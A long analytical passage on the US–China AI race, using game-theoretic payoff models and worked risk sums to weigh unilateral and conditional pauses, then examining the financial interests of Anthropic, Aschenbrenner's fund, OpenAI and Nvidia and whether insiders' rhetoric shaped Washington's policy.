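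The follower's enmity limits how careful the leader can be, because the follower decides whether to overtake. For countries, this means that how safely the United States can develop AI depends partly on how much Beijing fears an American victory. Talk of decisive military superiority would raise that fear, and a credible promise to share the benefits would lower it. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the same model to companies that promise in advance to share very large profits. Amodei's 2024 entente strategy included both the threat of military superiority and an offer to share the benefits, but he writes much less about the offer in his later essays.

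In this model, no team can stop, each team chooses only once, and the race ends when the first AI is built. These are large simplifications, and they matter most for whether a careful developer should stay in the race at all.

### Two kinds of game

Carlsmith thinks people too readily assume the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma. It may instead be what Katzke and Futerman called a trust dilemma, also known as an assurance game, in which each side would stop if it trusted the other to. In Carlsmith's example, the chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if your competitor does, and 10% if neither rushes. If your competitor is rushing, it makes sense to rush too, but if it isn't, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction.

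Whether that is enough to stop you from rushing depends on how you value the worlds in which people survive. In a simple scoring, extinction is worth 0, a world led by your own side is worth 1, a world led by the rival is worth *w*, and a world that neither leads is worth the midpoint of 1 and *w*. If rushing guarantees that you get there first, it is worth 0.5. Mutual restraint is worth 0.45(1 + *w*), which is greater only if *w* is above about 0.11. Below that, the game is a prisoner's dilemma again.

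| Value of a rival-led world (*w*) | Kind of game | Trust needed before restraint pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Prisoner's dilemma | No amount is enough |
| 0.2 | Assurance game | 91% |
| 0.5 | Assurance game | 63% |
| 0.8 | Assurance game | 37% |

Calling the race an assurance game doesn't show that stopping is sensible, because that also depends on the payoffs. Under Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, stopping requires only 11% confidence that China will hold back. Someone who thinks that Chinese dominance would be almost as bad as extinction needs to be nearly certain of China's restraint, and could agree with Carlsmith about the structure of the game and still race.

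Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from a prisoner's dilemma in which each side gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. They lower the payoff for a mutual race from 2 to 1 because of the risk of catastrophe, and the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3 because they doubt that a lead would be long enough to dominate anyone. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

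With those payoffs, however, racing never does worse than holding back. It gives the same 3 if the rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races, so a state with any doubt about its rival would still race. Their conclusion depends on the further claim that holding back makes a rival substantially less likely to race. A country that sees its rival racing will conclude that it must race too to avoid being dominated, while restraint leaves room for deals and deterrence. If China would certainly race against a racing America, the revised payoffs favour American restraint if it makes China more than one-third likely to hold back.

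They think no rival is certain to race no matter what, so they don't say what a country should do if it faces one that is. People who argue for a duty to lead have that case in mind.

Later models reach opposite results for much the same reason. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a catastrophe harms every player equally whoever causes it, so its size cancels out when a player compares waiting with deploying, and players race however terrible it would be. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose their speed at every moment, from a full stop to full speed. The danger grows as the better of their two systems gets further above a safety threshold, which itself rises at a steady rate. In this model, fear of disaster can hold both firms back, especially if they are patient and the danger rises steeply. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier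 AI* (2026) summarizes the result by saying that low risk sustains a permanent race and high risk rules it out.

Hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain in that second model, while *Racing to the precipice* reports that the danger increases as teams know more about one another. These findings are compatible because a team that can only choose how much safety to give up will give up more when it sees a close rival, whereas a firm that can also slow down in response to a rival's restraint benefits from seeing that restraint. Inspections would therefore help most if the governments had already agreed how each would respond to the results.

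### A worked sum

Much of the argument depends on how a rival would respond if the United States stopped. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of a catastrophe is 25% if the United States leads. If it stops, there is a 60% chance that a rival continues, and a rival that continues has a 50% chance of failing catastrophically. Stopping then carries a 30% risk (0.6 × 0.5), so leading is safer in this example.

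Now suppose American restraint makes the rival less likely to continue, lowering the probability from 60% to 40%. The risk from stopping falls to 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%, and stopping becomes safer, as it is whenever that probability is below 50%. Both cases assume the same American care and Chinese carelessness.

The sum leaves out several things, and they don't all favour the same side. One is the harm done if the rival succeeds. Suppose that success is a fraction *v* as bad as a catastrophe. In the more hopeful case, the expected harm from stopping is then 0.4 × (0.5 + 0.5*v*), which is below 25% only if *v* is less than a quarter. Anyone who fears an AI-enabled dictatorship as much as Amodei does would keep leading.

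The calculation also leaves out any danger from the rival while the United States leads. If America builds its AI safely but has a one-in-five chance of failing to contain a rival that continues, the risk from leading rises by 0.75 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 7.5 percentage points, to 32.5%. Stopping is then slightly safer than leading even if the rival has a 60% chance of continuing, as long as a rival's success would do almost no harm.

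Delay does harm too, since AI may cure diseases. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks this harm is tiny compared with the harm of stopping too little, and that the chance of never restarting is low because people wouldn't forget about something so valuable. Many people also distinguish a catastrophe they cause from one a rival causes, a difference that a sum of risks ignores. Carlsmith mentions, as one reason for dropping out of a race, the view that destroying humanity yourself is unacceptable even if somebody else will do it anyway.

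In this calculation, leading the race carries a 25% chance of catastrophe. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that officials in a race could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable. The calculation shows how easily this happens, because a 25% risk looks good compared with 30%.

### Whether to stop alone

In October 2026 Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, published *Against SURA*. SURA is his name for the strategy "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". As he defines it, careful companies must stop even if the race will go on without them, their employees should quit even if they work on alignment, and careful countries should restrict AI whatever other countries do. He also defines SURA as having "no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway". Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the full definition in *Scott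 Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*.

Alexander sorts strategies into Plan A, which here means any attempt at a global pause, and Plan C, which covers everything else. He prefers Plan A but thinks it probably won't happen. In the main version of Plan C, the companies that take alignment seriously widen their lead over the rest, pause together when AI is about to become dangerous, and work on making one AI as safe as possible. They release it at the last moment before the others catch up. He objects that SURA gives up the chances of Plan C, because if careful companies stop now and Plan A fails, no careful company will be in the lead when AI is about to become dangerous.

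Mowshowitz agrees that Plan A may fail and that the world needs a fallback, which he calls Alexander's strongest point. But he doubts that the two plans conflict as much as Alexander thinks, since many actions that help one also help the other. He thinks anyone building something that might kill everyone bears the burden of proving they have a very good reason to continue.

Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, objects that anyone can reason this way. He reads Plan C as saying that powerful AI is dangerous and we are the good guys, so we should build it first. He thinks this is in practice the same as the openly nationalist plan to win, only in a more thoughtful tone. Alexander's own earlier writing urged people to prefer methods that work better for those who are right than for those who are wrong, and Buterin argues that a race to build the strongest AI does not meet that standard.

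This objection applies even if one side is more careful than the other. Anthropic has some evidence that Chinese labs publish fewer safety tests and that at least one of their models refuses fewer dangerous requests. But a Chinese lab that thinks American companies are reckless, and can cite the Hugging Face break-in, would also conclude that it should lead. If every developer that considers itself careful follows the rule that careful developers should lead, they produce the race that the rule was supposed to make safe.

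In a reply, Alexander wrote that his first choice is a mutual pause and his second is a pause among the careful companies. But if bargaining failed, he saw no reason to press the better side to surrender. He argued that Ukraine shouldn't give up just because war is evil, and that no country should scrap its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs. Ben Pace (2026) answered with other analogies in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*. In one, drug cartels in Mexico are arming to overthrow the government, and a group of citizens arms to overthrow it first, promising to restore democracy afterwards. Pace asks whether the government, if it defeats the cartels, should reward the citizens' militia or arrest it.

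Alexander's and Pace's analogies differ in how dangerous the better side is. Ukraine's army doesn't threaten to destroy the world if it wins, whereas the citizens' militia threatens the country even though it means well. Alexander's comparisons make sense if the risk from a careful leader, 25% in the sum, is really close to zero, and Pace's make sense if it is close to the rival's 50%. Most people in this dispute put it somewhere between, so neither set of analogies can settle the dispute.

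### Pausing with a condition

The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, argued that Alexander had attacked the weakest kind of pause. In the version Irving defends, a frontier lab announces that it has stopped frontier training runs, and perhaps smaller-scale capabilities research. It defines the pause in terms of its own teams and projects, which is much simpler than agreeing on a definition with competitors. Its staff move to alignment and products instead of losing their jobs. If the pause doesn't cause others to pause, the lab resumes training.

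A conditional pause lets the United States find out whether its rival will also stop, and resume if it doesn't, whereas a permanent stop relies on the rival following. In the calculation, suppose that after a failed pause the United States has lost part of its lead and the risk rises from 25% to 30% once it resumes. If the rival has a 60% chance of continuing, the conditional pause carries a risk of 0.6 × 0.3, or 18%, compared with 25% for leading and 30% for stopping permanently. The conditional pause has the lowest risk of the three as long as the rival's chance of continuing is below 83%.

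That result is strong for a country facing one rival, but a company usually faces several. If each of three competitors independently has a 60% chance of continuing, the chance that at least one does is about 94%, and a pause that ends when any of them continues has a 28% risk, compared with just over 25% for two competitors. Irving's pause therefore looks better for a government, which can make all its own companies stop at once, than for one company acting alone. His plan partly allows for this, because the pausing lab would invite other companies and countries to join the pause and adapt its terms.

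The pause also has to be short. If there is a 60% chance that the rival continues, pausing loses its advantage once the delay adds about 17 percentage points to the risk. A government that waited a year for a clear answer from Beijing could easily add that much risk.

Alexander had treated a conditional pause as simpler to ask of a company than an unconditional one. Irving replies that it is difficult in practice, because companies rarely act on ambiguous evidence about how their competitors would respond. His own plan has the same difficulty at the end, when somebody has to judge whether the other companies have followed. A lab under commercial pressure may decide too early that they haven't. Lifland's group proposes a similar sequence for countries, which would require the same judgement about China.

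Carlsmith falls between the two camps. He thinks people should work hard to gain the ability to stop, which he calls "building the brakes", and that even a temporary slowdown could help a lot. He is fairly pessimistic about regulation within one country, and more so about agreements between countries. He also lists ways restraint can do harm, such as concentrating control of AI in a few hands or giving authoritarian states an advantage. He rejects the view that safety researchers should give up technical work and campaign for a stop instead. On this point he disagrees with some halt advocates more sharply than with Alexander.

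He also answers the objection that dropping out achieves nothing. A company that leaves the race can put more of its resources into safety research and share the results with everyone, including the companies still racing. It would have less access to the newest models, unless the leaders shared them, and less influence over recruits and regulators. For a company that doubts its own influence at the front, leaving may be the better use of its staff.

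A careful developer's duty to lead depends on how dangerous its own AI is. In an example where the rival is 60% likely to continue, leading is safer only while the leader's own risk stays below 30%. At 35%, by the same reasoning, the careful developer should stop. Amodei accepts this in principle, since he has promised that Anthropic would stop in that case. Embedded evaluators can check the evidence, but Anthropic itself judges whether the risk is too high, and it has a great deal of money at stake in the answer.

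## Money and institutional interests behind the rhetoric

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026 and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* that the shares closed their first day at just over $97. That made the company worth more than a trillion dollars, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever* (2026).

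The two insiders who made the best-known cases for staying ahead of China, Dario Amodei and Leopold Aschenbrenner, both have a financial interest in Anthropic. Amodei co-founded the company, and Aschenbrenner's hedge fund bought a stake in early 2025. OpenAI has also cited competition with China when asking the government for favours. Nvidia, by contrast, loses sales because of that competition.

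### Aschenbrenner's fund

When Aschenbrenner published his essays in June 2024, he was also raising money for a fund based on their thesis, as Lawfare noted. He named it Situational Awareness LP, after the essays. Its first backers included Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, and the investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. Fortune (2025) put the fund's assets at more than $1.5 billion in October 2025. The fund bought shares in chipmakers, power companies and data-centre businesses, and bet against industries that AI might leave behind.

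Aschenbrenner's fund had $45 billion in capital before July 2026, when falling chip shares nearly destroyed it, as Roytburg (2026) described in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel*. He had borrowed three to four dollars for every dollar of capital. As prices fell, his lenders demanded more collateral, and he sold shares to provide it, which pushed prices down further. Citadel, a much larger hedge fund, bought most of his publicly traded holdings at more than 10% below the market price. The fund had about $10 billion left.

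In his 24 November letter to investors, he reported a 65% loss for the third quarter and an 88.5% gain for the year to September, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* (2026). The loss for July alone was 67%, so the fund must have grown by about 6% over August and September. Ignoring withdrawals, it probably held a little under $11 billion at the end of September. AI shares fell again in October and Anthropic's rose in November, so the total may be quite different now.

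Anthropic is one of the largest holdings in Aschenbrenner's fund. In July he tried to sell part of the stake for $3.5 billion, about a third of what the fund had left, but the deal fell through. According to 凤凰网's *AI股神”167页投资信引爆硅谷，马斯克亲自下场点评* (2026), the stake has risen about 14.8-fold since he bought it, and his other main bets are memory chips and rented computing power. He has told investors that he may sell some of the Anthropic shares. Dina (2026) reported in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’* that he expects Nvidia to lose value but has stopped short selling for now.

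His ties to Anthropic are personal as well. In July he was about to marry Avital Balwit, Amodei's chief of staff.

A fund like this gains if fear of China leads governments and companies to spend more on chips, electricity and data centres, but it would gain from the same spending regardless of the reason. Investors needed to believe only Aschenbrenner's forecast of fast progress, not the rest of his essays. His proposal that the government merge the labs into a national programme might even have cost the fund money, because Anthropic's shareholders would have had to accept whatever terms the government offered. That wasn't a concern in June 2024, since the fund didn't yet own any Anthropic shares.

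### What Anthropic gains

Anthropic benefits from the race framing because it sells to the American government, which has more reason to buy its products if it sees AI as a contest with China. Anthropic launched Claude Gov, a version for national-security customers, in June 2025 and won a Defense Department contract a month later. According to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), Claude was the first frontier model allowed to run on the government's classified networks.

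Anthropic also competes with the Chinese labs that its proposals would hold back. Chip controls limit how many models those labs can train and how many customers they can serve. Action against distillation would stop them from cheaply copying what Anthropic spent heavily to develop. When chips are scarce, those that China can't buy are available to other buyers, and Anthropic needs enormous numbers of them.

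For now this protection is worth less than it might seem, because China's AI companies earn little by comparison. But their models are cheap and often free to download, which could limit what Anthropic can charge in future. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, accuses Anthropic of using talk of risk to suppress low-cost open models and strengthen its own position.

Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) makes a similar argument about one of Anthropic's domestic proposals, Amodei's call for mandatory outside testing of models above a certain size. Anthropic already pays for tests of this kind, so a legal requirement would add little to its costs but a good deal to those of a start-up or a university. A high enough size threshold, however, would exempt small developers.

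The Fudan analysts are also suspicious of the timing of Anthropic's appeal for a coordinated global pause. On 1 June 2026, a week after raising $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, the company filed confidentially to go public, and it published the appeal on 4 June. Its evidence of danger, such as its report that Claude had written over 80% of the code it merged in May, was also evidence that its product was good. The analysts are right that a warning like this can impress investors, but the timing proves little. A company growing this fast is nearly always about to raise money, so almost any warning it published would have looked well timed.

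Dave Karpf, who has long studied the manifestos of technology executives, thinks Amodei means what he writes but that his sincerity doesn't solve the problem. Karpf argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, that the company could revise them whenever they got in its way, and that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public". He also doubts the embedded evaluators could stay independent. They would work beside Anthropic's employees on similar tasks, so unless somebody matched Anthropic's salaries, they would eventually apply for jobs there. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in a fraud scandal.

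Karpf pointed out that supervisors inside banks have power because the law puts them there. In his November essay, Amodei asks Congress to require every frontier company to admit evaluators, which would partly address Karpf's point but not the problem of pay.

### OpenAI, Nvidia and the same race

In a July 2024 *Washington Post* op-ed, *Who Will Control the Future of AI?*, Sam Altman described a choice between a democratic vision of AI, led by the United States and its allies, and an authoritarian one. He asked for stronger security at the labs, clearer rules on exports and foreign investment, new international norms, and much more investment in data centres and power, which OpenAI needed more than almost anyone.

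OpenAI's requests became more specific in March 2025, when it responded to the White House's call for suggestions on a national AI plan. It asked for federal policy to shield companies from state AI laws if they cooperated voluntarily with Washington, arguing that the burden of those laws could help China. It also asked the government to protect the right to train models on copyrighted material. OpenAI warned that "the race for AI is effectively over" if Chinese developers could use any data and American ones could not. The *New York Times* was suing the company for copyright infringement at the time.

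OpenAI used competition with China to argue for the copyright solution that would cost it least. The argument has some merit, since a Chinese lab can ignore an American court. But a government that accepted it could still make companies pay authors through a compulsory licence, which would keep the data available.

Anthropic shares the premise that democracies must lead in AI, but it supported transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois that OpenAI wanted Washington to override. The laws were fairly light, so Anthropic probably gave up little by supporting them.

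Nvidia has the opposite financial interest. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the chip controls a failure and estimated that the Chinese market they threatened was worth about $50 billion. He argues that if Nvidia can't sell to China, Huawei will take its place, and developers around the world may end up building on Chinese technology. Huang also says that America must win. In November 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, whose chief executive was lobbying to restrict Nvidia's sales to China.

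These three companies all say that the United States should stay ahead of China, and each recommends the policy that would help its own business. Their interests therefore seem to affect the policies they ask for more than how they describe the contest. Their agreement on the goal doesn't help an official who shares it decide whether selling chips to China or withholding them would keep democracies in the lead.

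### Decisions that cost Anthropic money

Anthropic's conduct since 2025 is hard to explain by profit alone. In September 2025 it stopped selling Claude to companies majority-owned by Chinese firms, wherever those companies operate. Amodei later wrote that the decision cost Anthropic several hundred million dollars in revenue. That was probably at least a twentieth of its sales, since its annual revenue was running at a little over $5 billion at the time. The ban also benefited Anthropic by making it harder for Chinese labs to get the outputs they needed for distillation, but it would not have made sense for a company interested only in short-term sales.

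The dispute with the Pentagon was much more expensive. Anthropic's contract barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and in fully autonomous weapons. When the contract came up for renewal, the Defense Department asked Anthropic to remove those limits, and the company refused. On 27 February 2026 the president told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a designation the government had reserved for foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued, saying the label would reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight other companies, including OpenAI and Google, to use their AI on classified networks.

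The Fudan analysts interpret the dispute as part of Anthropic's effort to build a reputation for responsibility, and it did help that reputation. But billions of dollars is a very high price for publicity, even considering that Anthropic had a legal reason to estimate its losses on the high side.

On 12 June the Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company couldn't reliably separate users by nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. It said that the government was worried about a narrow way of getting round Fable 5's safeguards and that other companies' models had the same ability.

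The loss shows that the framing is commercially risky, but it isn't evidence of good faith, because Anthropic didn't choose it. Amodei had argued for years that powerful AI was a matter of national security and that the government should control exports of the chips needed for it. Officials who agreed could easily conclude that they should control exports of the models too. The day before the order, Amodei had published an essay asking for tighter chip controls and a coalition of democracies.

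### What an interest can show

A financial or institutional interest gives a speaker a reason to make a claim whether or not it is true. It doesn't show that the speaker disbelieves the claim, because people often choose careers and investments based on what they already believe. Someone may start an AI company or buy chip shares because they expect AI to transform the world. An interest also doesn't show that the claim is false. Huawei makes less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia no matter who cites the figure, and outsiders can check it using Epoch AI's work.

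A listener should give a speaker's word alone less weight when the speaker has an interest in the claim. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the listener thinks a claim is 50% likely to be true. A disinterested expert would make the claim 80% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false, so hearing it from that expert should raise the listener's confidence to 80%. A speaker who profits from the claim might make it 95% of the time if it were true and 60% of the time if it were false. Hearing it from that speaker should still raise the listener's confidence, but only to about 61%.

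By the same arithmetic, claims that hurt the speaker deserve extra weight. If somebody would make a damaging admission 40% of the time when it was true and 5% of the time when it was false, hearing it should raise confidence from 50% to about 89%. Amodei made this kind of admission when he conceded that a careful company at the front accelerates the whole field.

Amodei's interest in Anthropic's success matters most where outsiders can't check his claims. Only Anthropic's staff can see how close its unreleased models are to building their successors, so his interest is a good reason to want evaluators inside the company. It matters much less to his argument about chip controls, which depends mostly on public data.

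If Yudkowsky is right that the industry selects for founders who don't see how hard alignment is, they could all be honest and still hold biased views. Karpf similarly objects that good intentions are "easily warped in utterly predictable ways".

To help separate sincere belief from self-interest, an observer can ask whether people held their views before they had a financial stake in them, whether they have given anything up for those views, and whether the views change when their interests do. None of these tests is conclusive, because someone may adopt a view early in the hope of profiting later, a short-term loss may bring a valuable reputation, and people often have good reasons to change their minds.

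### Testing Aschenbrenner

Aschenbrenner does fairly well on the first test, because he held the main elements of his view about China before he had a fund. In a March 2023 blog post, *Want to Win the AGI Race? Solve Alignment*, he assumed that the United States should win and argued that solving alignment was the way to do it. While he was at OpenAI, he wrote a memo calling its security "egregiously insufficient" against theft by foreign actors, and he gave a company-wide talk that previewed themes of the essays.

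Aschenbrenner's fund and his essays are hard to separate. The blogger kiankyars (2026) found in regulatory filings that the fund registered its first offering in September 2024 and took its first investment that November. The essays had been out for months by then, but Aschenbrenner had been raising money from the start. Some former colleagues told Fortune they suspected he had laid the groundwork for the fund while still at OpenAI. The essays may therefore stress whatever was most likely to interest investors, even if he believed every word.

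He may have lost his job because of his views. He says OpenAI fired him over the security memo, which OpenAI denies. He has also taken a financial risk on his forecast of AI progress, since almost all his wealth was in the fund as of October 2025. But that risk doesn't show whether he was sincere about China or safety, because someone who cared about neither could have made the same investments.

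This gap troubles his critics in the AI safety world. One former OpenAI governance researcher told Fortune that some people who worry about extinction "basically think he sold out". Another former researcher said that he either no longer thinks the danger is a big deal or is arguably being disingenuous. The essays support a third possibility. He may think the danger is serious but manageable if America has a long lead, in which case investing in American AI is consistent with his beliefs. A former strategist in the effective altruism movement, from which much of the AI safety field grew, raised a better objection, that a fund of this size gives AI companies meaningful amounts of capital. Buying existing shares gives the company no money directly, but it raises the share price, which makes it cheaper for the company to raise more capital.

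Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher and Aschenbrenner's former roommate, defends the fund as a "theory of change", arguing that Aschenbrenner gains a credible voice in finance by betting on his own forecast. The investor Graham Duncan praised Aschenbrenner's foresight, pointing out that when DeepSeek's model caused a panic in January 2025, the fund bought shares while others sold. Douglas is a friend and Duncan has money in the fund, so their praise is somewhat weaker evidence. Several of the critics were anonymous former colleagues, whose motives are harder to judge.

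The third test raises a new question about his sincerity. In 2024 he expected a government-led programme and warned against leaving superintelligence in private hands. His November letter forecasts superintelligence in 2028 and says that OpenAI and Anthropic will together be earning more than $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. That forecast assumes that private companies, one of which he partly owns, will be very successful. He could hold both views if he expects the government to step in late. If it did try to take control of Anthropic, his response would be better evidence of his sincerity than anything he has done so far.

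### Testing Amodei

Amodei's concern about AI safety predates Anthropic. He co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016, when he worked at Google. It is harder to show that his views on China came before his business interests. In July 2023 he asked a Senate subcommittee to secure the supply of chips and chipmaking equipment so that the United States could keep its lead. Anthropic's revenue was then a tiny fraction of today's and it had no Pentagon contract, but he was already running a company that would benefit from such a policy.

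He does much better on costs, because the refused sales and the Pentagon dispute were both expensive. The refused sales are evidence that he wants to keep powerful AI from Chinese companies even when they would pay for it. The Pentagon dispute is evidence that he meant his warning about democracies misusing AI, and that he doesn't simply tell officials in Washington what they want to hear. The Fudan analysts object that in June he asked only for a ban on using fully autonomous weapons at home, which they see as an attempt to repair relations with the Trump administration. Their criticism of the ban's scope is fair, although his January essay had already accepted that democracies may need such weapons for defence.

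The Fudan analysts have institutional interests too. They work at a state university in the country the chip controls are meant to hold back, and Beijing has denounced Amodei's proposals. By the standard they apply to Anthropic, these interests are a reason to check their arguments rather than dismiss them. Their argument about testing costs holds up reasonably well.

Amodei wrote in January 2026 that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, so his personal fortune matters less than it otherwise would. The remaining 20% would still make him extremely rich, and the pledge does not reduce his influence over a trillion-dollar company.

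The best evidence against Amodei on the third test is Anthropic's decision to seek investment from Gulf states. He had argued that democracies must keep powerful AI out of the hands of authoritarian governments. In July 2025 *Wired* published a leaked memo in which he told staff about the decision and said it was hard to run a business on the principle that no bad person should ever benefit from its success. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund invested two months later. Amodei still opposed giving such governments chips or large data centres, which he distinguished from taking their money. The distinction is coherent, because an investor with no control over a model can't use it for conquest. But the change came when Anthropic needed a lot of capital, and he admitted in the same memo that the investments would enrich dictators.

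His position on China has stayed much steadier while his interests have changed. He asked for chip controls before Anthropic had government contracts, while it had them, and after it fell out with the government. He kept asking for them after the June order applied export restrictions to his own company.

Some of Amodei's recent changes go against Anthropic's commercial interest. He announced the six-week training delay and the waiting period for new models less than two weeks after the listing, when shareholders could punish him by selling. In September, Karpf had complained that Amodei wanted only rules that gave Anthropic an advantage, and cited former Federal Trade Commission chair Lina Khan's argument that the government should hold AI companies liable for harm. In November, Amodei opposed weakening AI companies' liability and said states should be free to go further than federal law.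 Both positions expose Anthropic to lawsuits and costs that it could have lobbied against, as OpenAI had lobbied against state laws.

Anthropic's self-imposed measures are small, though, and cost it far less than a real halt would. Its main safeguard against its shareholders is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can choose a majority of its board. OpenAI's board had similar power, but when it dismissed Altman in 2023, pressure from employees and investors overrode its decision.

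## What the rhetoric changed in Washington and Beijing

The insiders may have believed what they wrote and still had no effect on policy. To show that their framing contributed to a race, a halt advocate has to connect it to something a government did. Timing matters as much as similar language, because American officials were describing AI as a contest with China well before Aschenbrenner or Amodei published their essays.

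A link between an insider's argument and a decision is documented if the decision-makers pointed to the argument or openly responded to it. It is plausible if the timing fits and they had probably come across the argument, but no record shows that it swayed them. It is unsupported if nothing connects the two, or if the evidence suggests another cause.

### What officials already believed

In March 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had created and Eric Schmidt chaired, told the government to stay at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips. Like Amodei, the commissioners feared what authoritarian states would do with AI. But their main recommendations concerned chips, skilled workers and military use of AI, and they did not propose a race to AGI.

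The Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment in October 2022, twenty months before Aschenbrenner published his essays. Officials justified the rules by pointing to Chinese supercomputers that help design nuclear weapons and missiles, and to the surveillance of Chinese citizens.

People from the wider AI safety world took part in this earlier stage, although they did not work at frontier labs. Jason Matheny had worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied threats to human survival. He sat on Schmidt's commission and was the founding director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank started with money from a major funder of AI safety research. In September 2020 he asked a House committee for multilateral controls on chipmaking equipment. He worked in the White House in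 2021 and 2022. His CSET colleague Saif Khan made a similar case to the Senate in March 2021 and joined the National Security Council staff the next month.

Their involvement is on record, but the controls may not have depended on them. The first Trump administration had already cut Huawei off from chips made with American tools and pressed the Netherlands not to sell China the most advanced chipmaking machines. The US government might well have adopted the 2022 rules without advice from anyone worried about human extinction from AI.

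Between 2021 and 2024, some officials' goal changed from leadership in AI to AGI. The insiders could have caused that shift, but so could ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022 and made AGI a common topic of conversation.

### The commission's Manhattan Project

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission has advised Congress on the security side of relations with China since 2000. In November 2024 it made a new proposal its top annual recommendation, asking Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" dedicated to "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The government would sign multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Defense Department would give the project's supplies its highest priority.

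Aschenbrenner had predicted and recommended a national AGI project five months earlier. Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI write in *America's Superintelligence Project* that people in Silicon Valley had discussed the idea for years and that it "hit the mainstream" with his essays. Influential people had noticed the essays, including Ivanka Trump, who recommended them on X that September. The Harrises mention the commission's recommendation as one of a growing number of calls for the government to step in, but they offer no evidence that the commissioners got the idea from Aschenbrenner.

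The recommendation also differs from Aschenbrenner's plan. The commission's specific proposals covered money and supplies, but not locking down the labs, using a lead to slow down, or offering China a deal. If the commissioners did take the idea from him, they kept the race and left out his reasons for thinking the winner could survive it.

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission could easily have proposed a Manhattan Project for AI without Leopold Aschenbrenner's essays. The Manhattan Project is the obvious comparison for any crash programme in a dangerous technology, and Sam Altman reportedly warned intelligence agencies about a Chinese version in 2017. The commission had taken a hard line on China for years, and it held its main hearing on emerging technologies in February 2024, before the essays appeared. Some commissioners also had ties to industry. Jacob Helberg, who advised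 the chief executive of the defence contractor Palantir, told Reuters that energy was a bottleneck for training large models and suggested faster permits for data centres.

Safety-minded writers disagreed about whether their own community was to blame. Those who thought it was at least partly responsible had heard that many leading people in safety-minded policy circles agreed with what Aschenbrenner wrote about China, although the person who reported this gave it at most a 50% chance of being true and asked for corrections. They also saw the chip controls as an obvious forerunner, since the controls were meant to keep China behind.

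A writer on the other side of the argument went through the commission's list of testimonies and found only one organisation with likely ties to the community, CSET, which had supplied two of them. The writer read both quickly, and neither seemed clearly to encourage an arms race. Another writer recalled that CSET had spent much of its early effort showing that Washington exaggerated China's progress in AI. The witness list is better evidence than the rumours, but it covers only one route of influence, since commissioners and their staff also read essays and talk to people in private.

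Another suggestion was that arguments for beating China had been much more common in the community a few years earlier, so the commission might have absorbed a view that many of its original supporters had since dropped. This would complicate the question of blame. One writer illustrated how this could happen with an essay by Scott Alexander that called China the biggest problem with slowing AI down. Alexander thought a deal with China would be easier than solving alignment, but a hurried official could remember only the claim that China was the biggest problem.

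The other suggestion is that influence ran the other way. People in Washington will struggle to get a hearing if they say that AI will be enormously powerful but that there is no hurry to beat China to it, so safety-minded people who went to work there may have picked up the race framing from officials. If so, the two groups' shared language doesn't show who influenced whom.

The link to Aschenbrenner is plausible, but no public evidence makes it more than that. Congress has not created the programme. President Trump used the same comparison in November 2025, however, when his executive order launching the Genesis Mission compared its urgency with that of the Manhattan Project. The mission gives scientists AI tools and government data, but it is not a project to build AGI.

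### The Action Plan and a reader in the White House

The White House called its July 2025 AI Action Plan *Winning the Race*, and its opening line describes a race for global dominance. The tone resembles that of Aschenbrenner's essays, but Trump had used similar language for years. In February 2019, he signed an order on maintaining American leadership in AI. Three days into his second term, he made AI "dominance" official policy and ordered his staff to write the plan.

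The plan also goes against much of what the insiders wanted. It relies on private companies and fewer rules, whereas Aschenbrenner expected the government to take charge and Amodei wanted regulation alongside the chip controls. There is therefore no good evidence linking the aim of winning to the insiders.

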